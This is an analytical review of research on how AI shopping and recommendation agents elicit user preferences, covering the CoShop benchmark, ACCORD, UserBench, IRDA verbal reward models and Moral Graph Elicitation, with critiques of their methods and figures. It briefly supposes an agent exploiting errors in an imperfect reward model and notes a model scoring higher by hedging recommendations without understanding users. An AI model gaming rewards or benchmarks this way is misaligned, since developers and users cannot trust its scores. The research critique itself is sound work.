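CoPref sorts features by what a person needs to form a preference about them, using three terms from economics. A search feature, such as price, needs only a question, because the woman already knows she can spend $150. An experience feature needs examples, such as the picture that showed her she dislikes a high ankle. A credence feature, such as the stiffness of the sole, needs an explanation. Economists usually reserve "experience" for qualities a buyer learns about through use, such as whether the boots rub after ten miles, but in CoPref a description of the boots is enough.

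| Feature of the boots | Type for this buyer | Question | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Search | Works | Works | Works |
| Ankle height | Experience | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Sole stiffness | Credence | Fails | Fails | Works |

The types depend on the person. A mountain guide could answer a question about soles immediately, so for her stiffness is a search feature.

Write F for the set of all features that could matter, and S_t for the buyer's preference state, the set of features about which she has a preference at turn t. For an expert, S_t equals F from the start. For a CoPref user, S_1 contains only a few features, and each message from the agent can add more:

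S_{t+1} = S_t ∪ U_t

The symbol ∪ combines the two sets. U_t contains every feature that the agent's message at turn t addresses with an action that works for that type of feature. Suppose S_1 is {price}. If the agent asks about ankles and soles, the buyer says she doesn't know, and S_2 is still {price}. If the agent then shows her a low-cut pair with stiff soles, ankle height joins the set. Sole stiffness joins only after the agent explains it.

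This rule never removes a feature. One suitable action is always enough, and the buyer never forgets a preference or changes her mind. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications make the simulated user easier to help than real people, who may need several attempts and may revise what they settled on earlier.

### A check with 25 people

To test the model, the researchers asked 25 people, recruited by word of mouth, to imagine shopping for a sweater. Everyone saw questions about the same ten features, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style. They could write an answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Anyone who asked for help received it and then saw the question again.

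No participant answered all ten questions without help. People went on to write down a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation. Eleven of the 25 participants used both kinds of help. People differed in which features they needed help with, and gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone.

This is reasonable evidence that ordinary shoppers cannot answer every question, although the form made it unusually easy to ask for help. The evidence about what the help achieved is weaker, because Saracay and colleagues counted any written answer as a preference. A person who has just looked at several necklines can easily name one, much as the boot buyer could type "medium". Nobody checked whether participants still wanted the same thing later.

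Participants also received only the kind of help they had chosen, so the study cannot confirm CoPref's assumption that an explanation would have failed where examples worked. No one saw the question a second time without help, so some people might have answered simply because they had thought for longer.

### The four stages of CoShop

CoShop covers clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads, with between 26,000 and 40,000 items in each catalogue. It has 100 simulated users per domain, each based on a real person's history. The agent has to find a target item, which is the last one that person bought or rated highly. On average, a simulated clothes shopper starts with preferences about four of the roughly 37 features that apply to the target.

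1. **Conversation.** The agent talks to the user for up to five turns. It can ask 20 questions, show the user 10 items and retrieve 50 from the catalogue.
2. **Research.** The agent searches alone and can retrieve another 250 items.
3. **Report.** The agent describes its five recommendations.
4. **Selection.** The user picks one of the five, judging them only by the features in her final preference state.

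Saracay and colleagues measure how much the user learned with state completeness:

state completeness = |S_{T+1}| / |F(x*)|

The vertical bars count the features in a set, T is the last turn, and F(x*) is the set of features that apply to the target x*. If 20 features apply to the right pair of boots and the buyer ends up with preferences about eight of them, state completeness is 0.4.

Agent recall is the share of conversations in which the target is among the five recommendations. Team accuracy, the main score, is the share in which the user also picks it. Suppose 100 people want boots. The agent recommends the right pair to 60 of them, and 45 of those 60 choose it. Agent recall is then 60 percent and team accuracy is 45 percent.

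### Results for five models

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better. Each model worked with three kinds of user. The first stated every preference at the start, the second could answer any question but waited to be asked, and the third was a CoPref user. The table gives team accuracy in percent, averaged over the three domains.

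| Model | Everything stated at the start | Can answer any question | CoPref user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 51 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63 | 57 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40 | 65 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74 | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 33 | 16 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 supports the argument best, scoring 94.3 percent when given all the information but 27.6 percent with CoPref users. The highest score with CoPref users in any domain was GPT-5.2's 56 percent on clothes, and no model exceeded 20 percent on books.

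Saracay and colleagues conclude that agents fail because users learn too little, not because the agents are bad at finding items. This is convincing for Sonnet 4.6 but less so for some of the other models. Even with every preference stated, Haiku 4.5 ran out of room for text in 96 of 100 runs on both films and books, and GPT-4.1 mini often searched past its budget without finishing. GPT-5.2 found only 31 percent of the films with full information, so its 21 percent with CoPref users is weak evidence that it taught them too little.

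The median number of explanations per conversation was zero for all five models. Their instructions described the three kinds of feature and told them to explain unfamiliar ones. But the instructions also told them to keep messages brief, and CoShop counts an explanation only if it is at least a paragraph long. It would not count a single sentence about what a stiff sole does, even though that might be all a buyer needs.

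The researchers also write that no model unlocked a credence feature, but two of their transcripts contradict this. In both, the user asked how the fabrics differed, the agent (GPT-5.2 in one, Sonnet 4.6 in the other) explained, and the user then preferred cotton. These models can explain a feature well enough when a user asks, but they seldom volunteer an explanation, and a user who has never heard of a feature won't ask about it.

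They mostly asked questions instead. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already said. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, it asked eight questions in a row to check that the size, price and other requirements still applied. It also ended 37 percent of its conversations after two turns, apparently to save the user's time, and then did a lot of research on requests that were still vague.

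GPT-4.1 mini is older and smaller than GPT-5.2 but did better on average with CoPref users. It typically used all five turns and showed more items than any other model, and its users ended up with the most complete preferences in every domain.

### Complete descriptions of the items

The buyer learns little about a pair of boots if the agent describes them as brown, under $150 and available in her size, because she already asked for all of that. In 35 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, a user asked for more detail about a promising item and got the same features again.

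To find out how much this mattered, Saracay and colleagues replaced the descriptions agents gave during the conversation with automatic ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini's state completeness rose from 44 to 61 percent, and its team accuracy from 36 to 46 percent. Team accuracy for gpt-oss-120b, the only other model they tried this with, rose from 19 to 30 percent. Both models scored lower in all three domains when they could look up the user's past purchases or ratings.

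Part of the gain from complete descriptions comes from CoPref's update rule, under which the simulated user forms a preference about every experience feature in a description, however long the list is. H&M's catalogue has 77 features, and a real shopper would skip most of a list that long, especially by the tenth item. The experiment shows that agents left out useful information, but not how much of it a person would take in.

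Better-informed users also choose better. GPT-5.2 had the target among its five recommendations for 65 percent of clothes shoppers, but only 56 percent picked it. The researchers repeated the selection stage twice, first giving users complete reports on the five items, then also giving them all their preferences. For every model except gpt-oss-120b, missing preferences explained more of the gap than poor reports did. Fully informed users picked the target more often than the agents had ranked it first.

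### Treating a purchase as a set of preferences

CoShop treats every feature of the target as something the user wants. Even if a woman bought boots with red laces only because the shop had no others, the simulated buyer wants red laces. About 88 features apply to a typical film, including whether it involves a heist or zombies, and few people have 88 preferences about a film. An agent could therefore serve a real user well and still score low on state completeness.

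Choosing a different pair of boots that would suit the buyer just as well also counts as a failure. A second measure, scored up to 100, gives credit for similar items. On clothes, GPT-5.2's users averaged 92, compared with 68 for a baseline that picked at random from 500 items matching the initial request. So in many of the failures on clothes, users may have chosen something similar to the right item.

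CoShop decides which features a user needs help with by comparing her history with the catalogue:

s = log₂(share of the catalogue with this value / share of her history with this value)

If 10 percent of the clothes in the catalogue are green but 40 percent of her past purchases were, the score s is log₂(0.10/0.40), or −2. A score below −1 makes colour a search feature, because she evidently likes green. Colour is an experience feature if the score is at least −1 but below 1, and a credence feature if the score is 1 or higher or she has never bought anything green.

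This measures what people usually buy, which is a poor guide to what they understand. In the resulting data, whether an item is vegan is a credence feature for all 100 clothes shoppers, as is the author's name for all 100 readers. The vegetarian buying boots would have refused leather as soon as anybody asked, but a simulated shopper like her would have to read a paragraph about vegan clothing before she could.

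The simulated user also misunderstands some questions. The model that plays her, gpt-oss-120b, has to work out which features each message refers to. It agreed with human annotators on 94 percent of 50 judgements about items but on only 74 percent of 50 questions. When it found no relevant feature in a question, the annotators agreed 59 percent of the time, so an agent could ask a good question and be told that the user doesn't know.

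Saracay and colleagues tried to remove this problem by requiring agents to name the catalogue feature they meant. GPT-4.1 mini then invented feature names, and its team accuracy fell from 36 to 6 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that misread questions were not the main cause of failure, but the new format introduced so many errors that the result is weak evidence. The gap between users who can answer anything and CoPref users is probably more reliable than the scores, because misread questions should lower both groups' scores.

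### Preferences that change during the conversation

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already tested agents with users who reveal their wishes gradually. Its simulated travellers know what they want from the start but mention it only when the agent asks about the right subject or the conversation has stalled. Even then they are indirect. A traveller who wants a direct flight might say that she keeps a tight schedule and likes to spend little time in transit. In CoPref's terms, these preferences all concern search features, but the agent has to interpret the travellers' answers, which CoShop mostly doesn't require.

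In the main test, none of the eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, uncovered more than about 26 percent of the preferences by asking. Qian and colleagues also let the models recommend several options for each booking and counted the best one. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, although its conversations revealed only 15 percent of the preferences, down from 27 percent. The model was evidently covering more possibilities without understanding the travellers any better. CoShop guards against this by measuring what the user has learned separately from whether she gets the right item.

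*ACCORD* (2026) introduced a benchmark for shopping and travel in which some preferences change or appear along the way. It has four types, which the boot buyer can illustrate:

- **Hard underspecification.** She needs a size 39 but hasn't mentioned it.
- **Soft underspecification.** She would like brown boots but could live with grey ones.
- **Unachievable preference.** She wants to pay at most $80, and no suitable pair is that cheap. Once the agent tells her so, she will go up to $120.
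- **Triggered preference.** She has never heard of removable insoles, and wants them as soon as the agent mentions a pair that has them.

A triggered preference resembles an experience feature in CoPref. CoShop's main addition is the unachievable preference, because a CoPref user never gives up anything she wants. Real shoppers often have to, and an agent that treats their first answer as final will keep searching for something that doesn't exist, such as the boots they want at $80.

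Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied every preference in at most 29 percent of shopping tasks and 21 percent of travel tasks. In shopping, the models' average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 out of 1 for hard underspecification, but from 0.09 to 0.30 for triggered preferences. In travel, Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on triggered preferences (0.65) than on unachievable ones (0.61), although the paper calls triggered preferences the hardest type in both domains. A travel agent chooses from only about 14 options per booking, and the right option always satisfies the triggered preference. The agent can therefore get credit for satisfying it even if the traveller never learns that the feature exists.

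The simulated users may also have made the agents look worse than they were. In checks on the transcripts, the users failed to reveal a preference in about a quarter of the cases where the agent had triggered it by mentioning the right feature.

The researchers also tried making the models state before every step whether they were uncertain about the user's preferences. This did not consistently help, and the weaker models asked so many questions that they often failed to finish. The agents in CoShop were likewise told to explain unfamiliar features but rarely did. *ACCORD* recommends training models for this kind of collaboration, as Kim and colleagues did with DiscoverLLM, instead of relying on prompts.

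### Who chooses what to explain

In both new benchmarks, as in DiscoverLLM's simulation, a script determines in advance what the user will come to want. The *ACCORD* buyer's limit is $120 however the agent negotiates. In CoShop, if the target has stiff soles, a buyer who gets a full explanation of soles always ends up wanting stiff ones. CoPref therefore models the discovery of preferences, although Saracay and colleagues call it construction.

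What the agent chooses to explain also influences a real buyer. If it explains soles, it suggests that soles matter. She may then pay extra for a stiff pair and accept boots that are too narrow, because the agent never mentioned width. Even an accurate explanation can push her toward or away from a stiff pair, depending on whether it focuses on rocky ground or flat paths.

In the CoShop transcript with Sonnet 4.6, the model described four kinds of fabric, noted that linen wrinkles a lot and chiffon needs careful washing, and recommended cotton or a stretch fabric. The user replied that she wanted cotton. The target was made of cotton, so the explanation had worked. If a real shopper had given the same reply, it would be hard to know whether she had understood the fabrics and formed a view or had just taken the advice.

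CoShop cannot distinguish these two cases either, because it checks only whether an explanation is long enough and covers the target's value, not whether it is accurate or balanced. Training an agent to score well on CoShop would therefore not favor a fair account of cotton over a sales pitch for it.

If an agent explained nothing, however, the buyer would still be influenced by what shops display. She would choose by price, colour and brand, and might learn that width matters only after the boots gave her blisters. A friend who knew about boots would mention width. The objection is therefore a reason to examine how an agent chooses what to explain. CoShop instructs agents to pick the unknown features with the most impact, but state completeness weights every feature equally, so a decorative trim counts as much as the fit. To judge which features of real boots matter most, a developer could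 start with the reasons people give for returning them.

Saracay and colleagues compare their buyer to a person doing scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI system that knows more than she does. They suggest that an agent could teach her enough to supervise it better. It could, but she would then depend on the agent to tell her what to check, and would probably miss any problem it left out.

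A shopper has the same difficulty when the seller runs the assistant, as Amazon does with Rufus. A shop with too many waterproof boots in stock has a motive to teach shoppers about waterproofing. Economists have long worried about sellers who know more than their customers, including in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973), one of the papers from which CoPref takes its three types. A buyer who needs an explanation of soles will find it hard to notice that it is one-sided, so it would help to get a second explanation from someone who isn't selling boots.

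## Guided reflection that produces a personal reward model

Someone who wants a household robot to treat her guests with respect may know all the relevant facts and still not have decided what respect requires, for example whether the robot should tidy a guest's room without asking. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), which helps people define a term like "respect" for themselves by judging examples. The system then uses the conversation to judge new behaviour on their behalf.

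### From a reaction to a criterion

In the larger of their two studies, people defined respect for a character in a simple computer game. The game takes place on a grid of four orchards, each belonging to one character. The blue character earns points for picking apples and none for collecting garbage, and it can walk into its neighbours' orchards. The conversation has five steps:

1. **Choose scenes.** A program sorts more than 1,000 recordings of the game into groups of similar ones and picks the most typical recording from each group.
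2. **Ask for reasons.** The user watches each scene and says, in one to three sentences, whether the blue character acts respectfully and why.
3. **Suggest a criterion.** A language model reads her explanations alongside a text version of the scenes. It tells her which feature her verdicts seem to depend on and names others she could consider.
4. **Reflect.** She says whether the guess is right and why the other features do or don't matter to her. If this changes her mind, she can go back and judge the scenes again.
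5. **Ask about an unclear case.** The model predicts her verdicts on other scenes, and the program asks her to explain the one where the model is least certain.

The program measures uncertainty in step 5 from the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible verdicts:

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, U is 0.02 and there is little reason to ask. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.90.

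The conversation then becomes the reward model, without further training. A language model reads the whole conversation and a text version of a new scene, then predicts whether this user would call the behaviour respectful. A yes counts as a reward of 1 and a no as 0. Blair and colleagues call this a verbal reward model.

An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), gives a simplified example of the reply in step 3. The model replies that the user's verdicts seem to depend on whether the character stays in its own orchard, and suggests that she could also consider whether it helps to pick up garbage and whether it steals apples. Suppose she had only said that the character seemed pushy when it wandered next door. She might now answer that visits are fine if it comes to clear garbage, but not if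 it takes apples. The model can check a new scene for stolen apples more easily than for pushiness.

Real participants' criteria were often more complicated. Some thought it acceptable to enter an orchard if its owner had trespassed first, and some cared whether the character collected garbage before it ate an apple. A reward model given only one moment of the game could not apply these rules, so IRDA's model takes the whole scene as input.

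### How pooling can erase a minority

Developers usually train a single reward model on comparisons from many people. Suppose ten people compare two scenes. In the first, the blue character clears garbage from a neighbour's orchard, and in the second, it stays out. Seven people prefer the first scene, and three prefer the second because they consider entering the orchard an intrusion. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first scene scores 0.85 points higher, because 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85)) is 0.70. An agent trained to get the highest score will then enter the orchard every time, including for the three people who object.

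The scores don't show whether a minority exists, because the difference would also be 0.85 if all ten people had been undecided and each had picked the first scene 70 percent of the time.

With ten personal reward models, each person's agent could follow her view. A shared agent still requires a compromise, but its developer can see who objects and look for behaviour that everyone accepts, such as entering only while the owner is there. IRDA's ones and zeros do not show how strongly the three object, though their explanations might. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approach between these extremes, learning several reward functions from the pooled comparisons without knowing who made which. Moral Graph Elicitation, another interview method, combines many people's values.

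### Results of the two studies

Blair and colleagues recruited 21 people at the University of Waterloo for the orchard game. Another nine judged dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a collection of scenarios in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, and the choice determines which people or animals it hits. After the conversation, participants all labelled the same 50 scenes. Twenty served as the test, and the researchers used the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison, one on each person's labels and one on everyone's combined.

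| Percent correct | Orchard game | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reward model with reflection | 68 | 65 |
| Verbal reward model without reflection | 59 | 53 |
| Personal neural network | 59 | 79 |
| Pooled neural network | 48 | 77 |

Each orchard figure is the average of a model's accuracy on scenes the person called respectful and its accuracy on scenes she called disrespectful, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50.

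In the orchard game, the model with reflection did best and needed only four example scenes per person. In the car study, it used six, and both neural networks beat it easily. A second pair of networks, which worked from pictures of the dilemmas, scored 67 percent (personal) and 77 percent (pooled). These results fit Blair and colleagues' recommendation to use their method when people's values differ and labels are scarce. Blair (2025) also claims in *Deliberative Machines*, a master's thesis on the same system, that the system's advantage over methods without reflection is greatest when values differ. The figures do not support that, because the advantage was 9 points in the orchard game and 12 in the car study, where participants agreed more.

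The method needs fewer examples but can take more of a person's time. The conversation about the car took 18 minutes on average. At the speed participants labelled scenes, 30 labels would take about seven minutes, and a network trained on those labels was 14 points more accurate.

Participants disagreed about respect. The researchers found 12 features in their explanations, and only one pair of participants used the same set. One person cared only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each.

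Blair and colleagues also count the pooled network's failure to beat chance with 630 labels as evidence of this disagreement. I find this less convincing. Participants agreed with one another more often than chance, so a network that had learned the majority's verdicts should have scored above 50 percent. The 630 labels covered at most 50 different scenes, since everyone labelled the same ones, so the network probably failed in part because it was trained on too few scenes. But the personal networks were trained on just as few scenes and did somewhat better, so disagreement probably played a part as well.

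A more direct test would have the language model predict a person's verdicts from somebody else's conversation. If it did almost as well as it did with her own, the reward model would not be very personal. Blair and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they did not train an agent with any of these reward models. A reward model with a balanced accuracy of 68 percent makes many mistakes, and an agent trained on it could learn to exploit them. The researchers built the system with GPT-3.5, so a current model might make fewer mistakes.

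### Reflection or just more text

The comparison between the two verbal reward models does not isolate the effect of the reflective questions. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the model without reflection used only what participants had said before step 3. According to the 2025 version, it also used the kind of scene chosen in step 5, although the results are the same in both. In both versions, the model with reflection had more text about each participant, including the suggested criteria and the participant's responses to them. No comparison group wrote the same amount without being asked to reflect, for example by explaining a few more scenes. The extra material evidently helped, but this could be simply because the model had more text to use.

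Another problem is that participants labelled the test scenes after the conversation, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect. Suppose a woman at first objects only to trespassing. The system suggests that she consider garbage, she decides that it matters, and she labels the test scenes accordingly. The model without reflection has only her earlier explanations, so it gets these scenes wrong. The model with reflection gets them right and receives credit for predicting a criterion that the system had suggested to her.

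It is hard to say how often this happened. Seven of the 21 people in the orchard study went back to judge the scenes again. Only one of the nine in the car study did, but accuracy in that study was still higher with reflection. Blair and colleagues infer that reflection helps people express even views that stay the same. That may be right, though a longer description of a fixed view would have the same effect. The gain in the car study is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 27 points. The interval is lopsided, which suggests that one or two people may account for much of the gain.

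To separate these explanations, researchers could have everyone label some scenes first, then randomly assign them to answer either the reflective questions or an equal number of plain requests for more detail. They could also have the system suggest garbage to some people and apples to others, to see whether its suggestions shape what people mean by respect.

### Editing an AI's account of one's taste

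IRDA's suggested criterion is a short description of the user, which she can accept or correct. In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people a longer description to edit. They added a page to the film recommendation site MovieLens with three boxes of text about what the user had enjoyed recently, what she had liked over the years and what she disliked.

GPT-4o mini wrote the text from the user's highest and lowest ratings. For the two long-term boxes, a program first grouped the tags that MovieLens users had attached to those films, then the model summed up each group in a sentence. The user could rewrite any of the text. Once she had rated enough new films, the program produced a new summary that took her edits into account.

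The trial ran for eight weeks in the spring of 2025. Of 1,775 active users who visited the site, 216 edited their summary at least once. They kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about their long-term likes, but deleted or largely replaced more than half of the text about their dislikes. One user's summary included the claim that they tended to dislike films with strong female characters, such as those played by Sarah Michelle Gellar. The user replaced this with "Reality TV is garbage".

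Three researchers checked 100 sets of the model's summaries against the groups of tags and found 98 percent of them accurate. The problem is that the tags can't show why someone gave a film a particular rating. If a woman gives low ratings to three films with strong heroines because all three were badly written, the tags still make it look as though she objects to the heroines.

Ratings can also reflect somebody else's taste. One summary of a user's recent viewing listed comedy, drama and action, along with several actors and directors. The user deleted all of it and gave a one-sentence explanation that nobody could have inferred from their ratings. They had been watching films with their girlfriend, who did not like deep plots, fantasy worlds or good action, so they had looked for easygoing comedies and mild science fiction.

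### Recommendations and self-understanding

Sun and colleagues kept the edits separate from the system that recommends films, so the edits could not improve anyone's recommendations. The recommender still used the ratings that the girlfriend had influenced.

Evidence that people understood themselves better is thin. Only 26 of the 216 editors completed the survey afterwards. They were moderately satisfied but reported limited help in understanding their own preferences. Sun and colleagues still conclude that the page made users more aware of their interests, based partly on four people who described their taste before and after the trial. One of them first wrote about going through phases of different genres, and later wrote more precisely about choosing by mood and sometimes exploring one foreign director's work.

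But another of the four had said only that they wanted a graph the first time, without describing their taste, so their second answer was bound to be more specific. A third went from a broad description to naming one film they hated and one they loved. With four people and no comparison group, the improvements could easily come from writing the description a second time.

People who edited their summaries also used the site more. Those who edited at least twice, for example, changed old ratings far more often than those who never edited. Sun and colleagues see this as a sign of reflection, but the people who chose to edit were already logging in and changing ratings more often before the trial. The researchers adjusted for earlier activity, but someone who was about to spend a month on her film collection might still have edited the page and corrected her ratings for that reason. Sun and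 colleagues describe another group as having only read and reflected. This group consists of all 1,559 people who made no edits, so it may include many who never opened the page.

### Whether a draft corrects or anchors

A draft summary of someone's preferences makes some errors easy to correct. A woman who would never think to write "I have nothing against strong heroines" can delete a sentence saying she dislikes them. Omissions are harder to notice. If the summary leaves out documentaries, which she loves, she may not think to add them.

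People may also stay too close to the draft, as Lichtenstein and Slovic thought their gamblers stayed too close to the prize when pricing a bet. Someone editing a description of herself could keep its categories and change only a few names. This doesn't always happen, as the user who deleted the whole summary and wrote about their girlfriend shows.

The trial cannot show how common it is. People kept most sentences about their likes, perhaps because the sentences were accurate, but some were too vague to reject. One sample sentence says only that films with Oscar nominations are known for outstanding acting and storytelling. Rewording and deletion peaked in the second week and then declined, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a sign that the AI's account of users was converging with the users' own. People may equally have lost interest in the page or come to accept its description of them.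 Later summaries also drew on users' earlier edits, so there may have been less to correct.

Researchers could measure anchoring by giving similar users drafts that emphasise different but equally accurate parts of their history. A simple precaution is to have the user write a few lines about her taste before seeing the draft, so she can compare the two. IRDA already follows roughly this order, with users explaining their verdicts before the model suggests a criterion.

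## Interviewing people about their values: Moral Graph Elicitation

IRDA gives each person their own reward model. But a company that runs one chatbot for everyone has to combine people's views, which is hard when those views conflict. Suppose a Christian girl tells ChatGPT that she is considering an abortion. One person might want ChatGPT to dissuade her, and another might want it to defend her right to choose.

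*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) suggests asking both people what ChatGPT should pay attention to when it replies. In the study, some answers were about helping the girl find people with more life experience, and others were about encouraging her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. A chatbot can do both in the same reply. The paper's method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people and collect such answers, then asks the participants which ones are wiser.

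### Why ask for the value behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it records that a person ranks one option above another but not why. Suppose a woman turns down a job in a distant, noisy city. If she wants to live near her father, she will also turn down a job in a distant, quiet town. If she only dislikes noise, she may take it. Her first choice does not show what she will do next. By contrast, words like "health" and "honesty" are "thick" because they both describe something and evaluate it.

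They propose modelling a decision in three steps. The person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs those judgements against each other, and then chooses. Sometimes the second step fails. For example, someone may be deciding whether to leave a democracy where she risks poverty for a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, but also not find them equally good. A reward model that gives each option a single score cannot represent this.

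Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second reflects something they care about beyond the choice itself. The researchers admit this distinction is a bit vague.

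Taylor and another philosopher, Ruth Chang, also supply the account of how values fit together. Taylor holds that a person can learn by moving from one value to another that corrects an error or omission in the first. Chang holds that a more comprehensive value can sometimes settle a conflict between two others, such as honesty and tact, by showing when each should come first. Klingefjord and colleagues combine these ideas to define value A as "wiser" than value B in a given context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it with other concerns.

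### From an interview to a card

Participants picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: the question about abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. GPT-4 then asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

People often begin with a rule or a slogan, so GPT-4 had instructions to ask what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask about a time the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied, and 97 percent ended up with a card.

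The list makes it easier to tell whether two people mean the same thing by a word. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be called "honesty". One is about the strength of the evidence for a claim, another about how the listener might misunderstand it, and the third about whether saying it feels true to oneself.

To avoid duplicates, a program compared each new card with the existing ones before the participant saw it. If an existing card seemed to express the same value, the program showed the participant that card instead. Some people therefore approved a card that GPT-4 had written after interviewing somebody else.

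### How a value rises to the top

GPT-4 next looked for pairs of cards in which one might be a wiser version of the other, and wrote short stories about people who moved between them. In one story, the narrator used to believe in discipline but often felt exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, the narrator concluded that curiosity works better. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

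If most voters said yes, the program drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for a context such as "when motivation is an issue". According to *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same study by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, the program dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way or if the answers were too mixed. The cards and arrows together make up the moral graph.

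To find the wisest value for a context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, a formula that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. In its simplest form, the score of a card v is

score(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ score(u) / n(u)

The sum covers every card u with an arrow to v, and n(u) is the number of arrows that leave u. The usual weight is 0.85. For example, a small invented graph about motivating a child has arrows from Clear Rules and Fair Rewards to Discipline, and from Discipline to Curiosity.

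| Card | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Rules | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Fair Rewards | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Discipline | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) | 0.41 |
| Curiosity | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 | 0.49 |

Discipline has two arrows pointing to it and Curiosity has only one, so Discipline would win a simple count. Curiosity wins under PageRank because its one arrow comes from a card that scores well. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to recruiting through referrals, where each person names the best candidate they know and the recruiter follows the chain. Ranking cards this way assumes that people who find Discipline wiser than Clear Rules would say the same of Curiosity, which the researchers say needs more study.

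The winner also depends on which stories GPT-4 writes. If it never writes the one about moving from Discipline to Curiosity, Curiosity's score drops to 0.15 and Discipline wins, although nobody has changed their mind. The study's 85 cards make 3,570 possible pairs, but its graph has only 100 arrows. Many of the other pairs combine cards from different questions and need no comparison. Even so, GPT-4 had a lot of influence over which comparisons people made.

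### Six criteria and 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues call the moral graph an "alignment target", meaning a data structure that developers can turn into a goal for training a model. They set six criteria for a good one:

- **Fine-grained:** it gives specific guidance about how to behave in a particular context.
- **Generalizable:** its values also apply to situations that nobody asked about.
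- **Scalable:** it gets wiser as more people take part.
- **Robust:** outsiders find it hard to manipulate.
- **Legitimate:** the people it affects recognise and endorse its values.
- **Auditable:** people can inspect it and trace a model's behaviour back to it.

The test of Moral Graph Elicitation had 500 participants, recruited through Prolific to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1 percent said that they felt well represented, 75.2 percent that they had gained respect for the other participants, and 70.3 percent that they had learned something about other people's values.

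The researchers also report that 89 percent of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. But the question was only whether each participant's own card had ended up in a fair position, and it showed the card with two neighbours, one that voters considered wiser and one they considered less wise. A participant could say yes without having an opinion about the other 82 cards. An appendix describes the 89 percent as the share of people who endorsed the wiser card ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim than the question supports.

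For comparison, two groups of 300 people used Pol.is, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on them. Anthropic had used it to collect principles for a chatbot. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant. But people may feel better represented after any conversation about their lives, and no group had such a conversation without the cards and stories. The Meaning Alignment Institute also cautions that participants judged only the process, and that their satisfaction will probably fall once a graph has consequences some of them dislike.

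The evidence for two of the other criteria is weaker than it looks. To test whether values generalise, the researchers asked participants which cards would be wise to apply to their chosen question. Participants picked 38.2 percent of the cards written for that question and 38.3 percent of the cards written for the other two. But the program mainly showed people cards that resembled their own, which would make the two figures similar. A card vague enough to suit any question would also pass this test.

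In the robustness test, people whose opening message sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else, which suggests they did not resent having a slogan turned into a card. The test did not examine whether an organised campaign could influence the graph, and Klingefjord and colleagues say malicious participants would require other measures.

### Did experience rise to the top?

Voting usually gives an expert no more influence than anyone else, and choosing experts in advance means somebody has to decide who they are. Klingefjord and colleagues claim that their method often brings experts' values to the top without anyone having to name the experts. In the abortion case, they counted women who had considered having an abortion as experts.

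A language model found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 different cards. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came from 22 percent of the conversations, or about 13 people. As the program added more votes, this card rose to the top of the PageRank order, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly.

This shows that PageRank can lift a card that a simple count would not, but it is weak support for the word "often". The researchers tracked one card for one question and do not report what happened to the other 19, or how many people without this experience produced the same card. PageRank doesn't use information about anyone's experience, so the card may have risen for other reasons. A better test would follow all 20 cards and compare them with cards from people who had never faced the decision.

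In one published interview, a participant says that she once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. That experience seems to make her an expert by the researchers' definition, but her card, "Religious Adherence", lost to another about personal growth through faith.

### Whose words are on the card?

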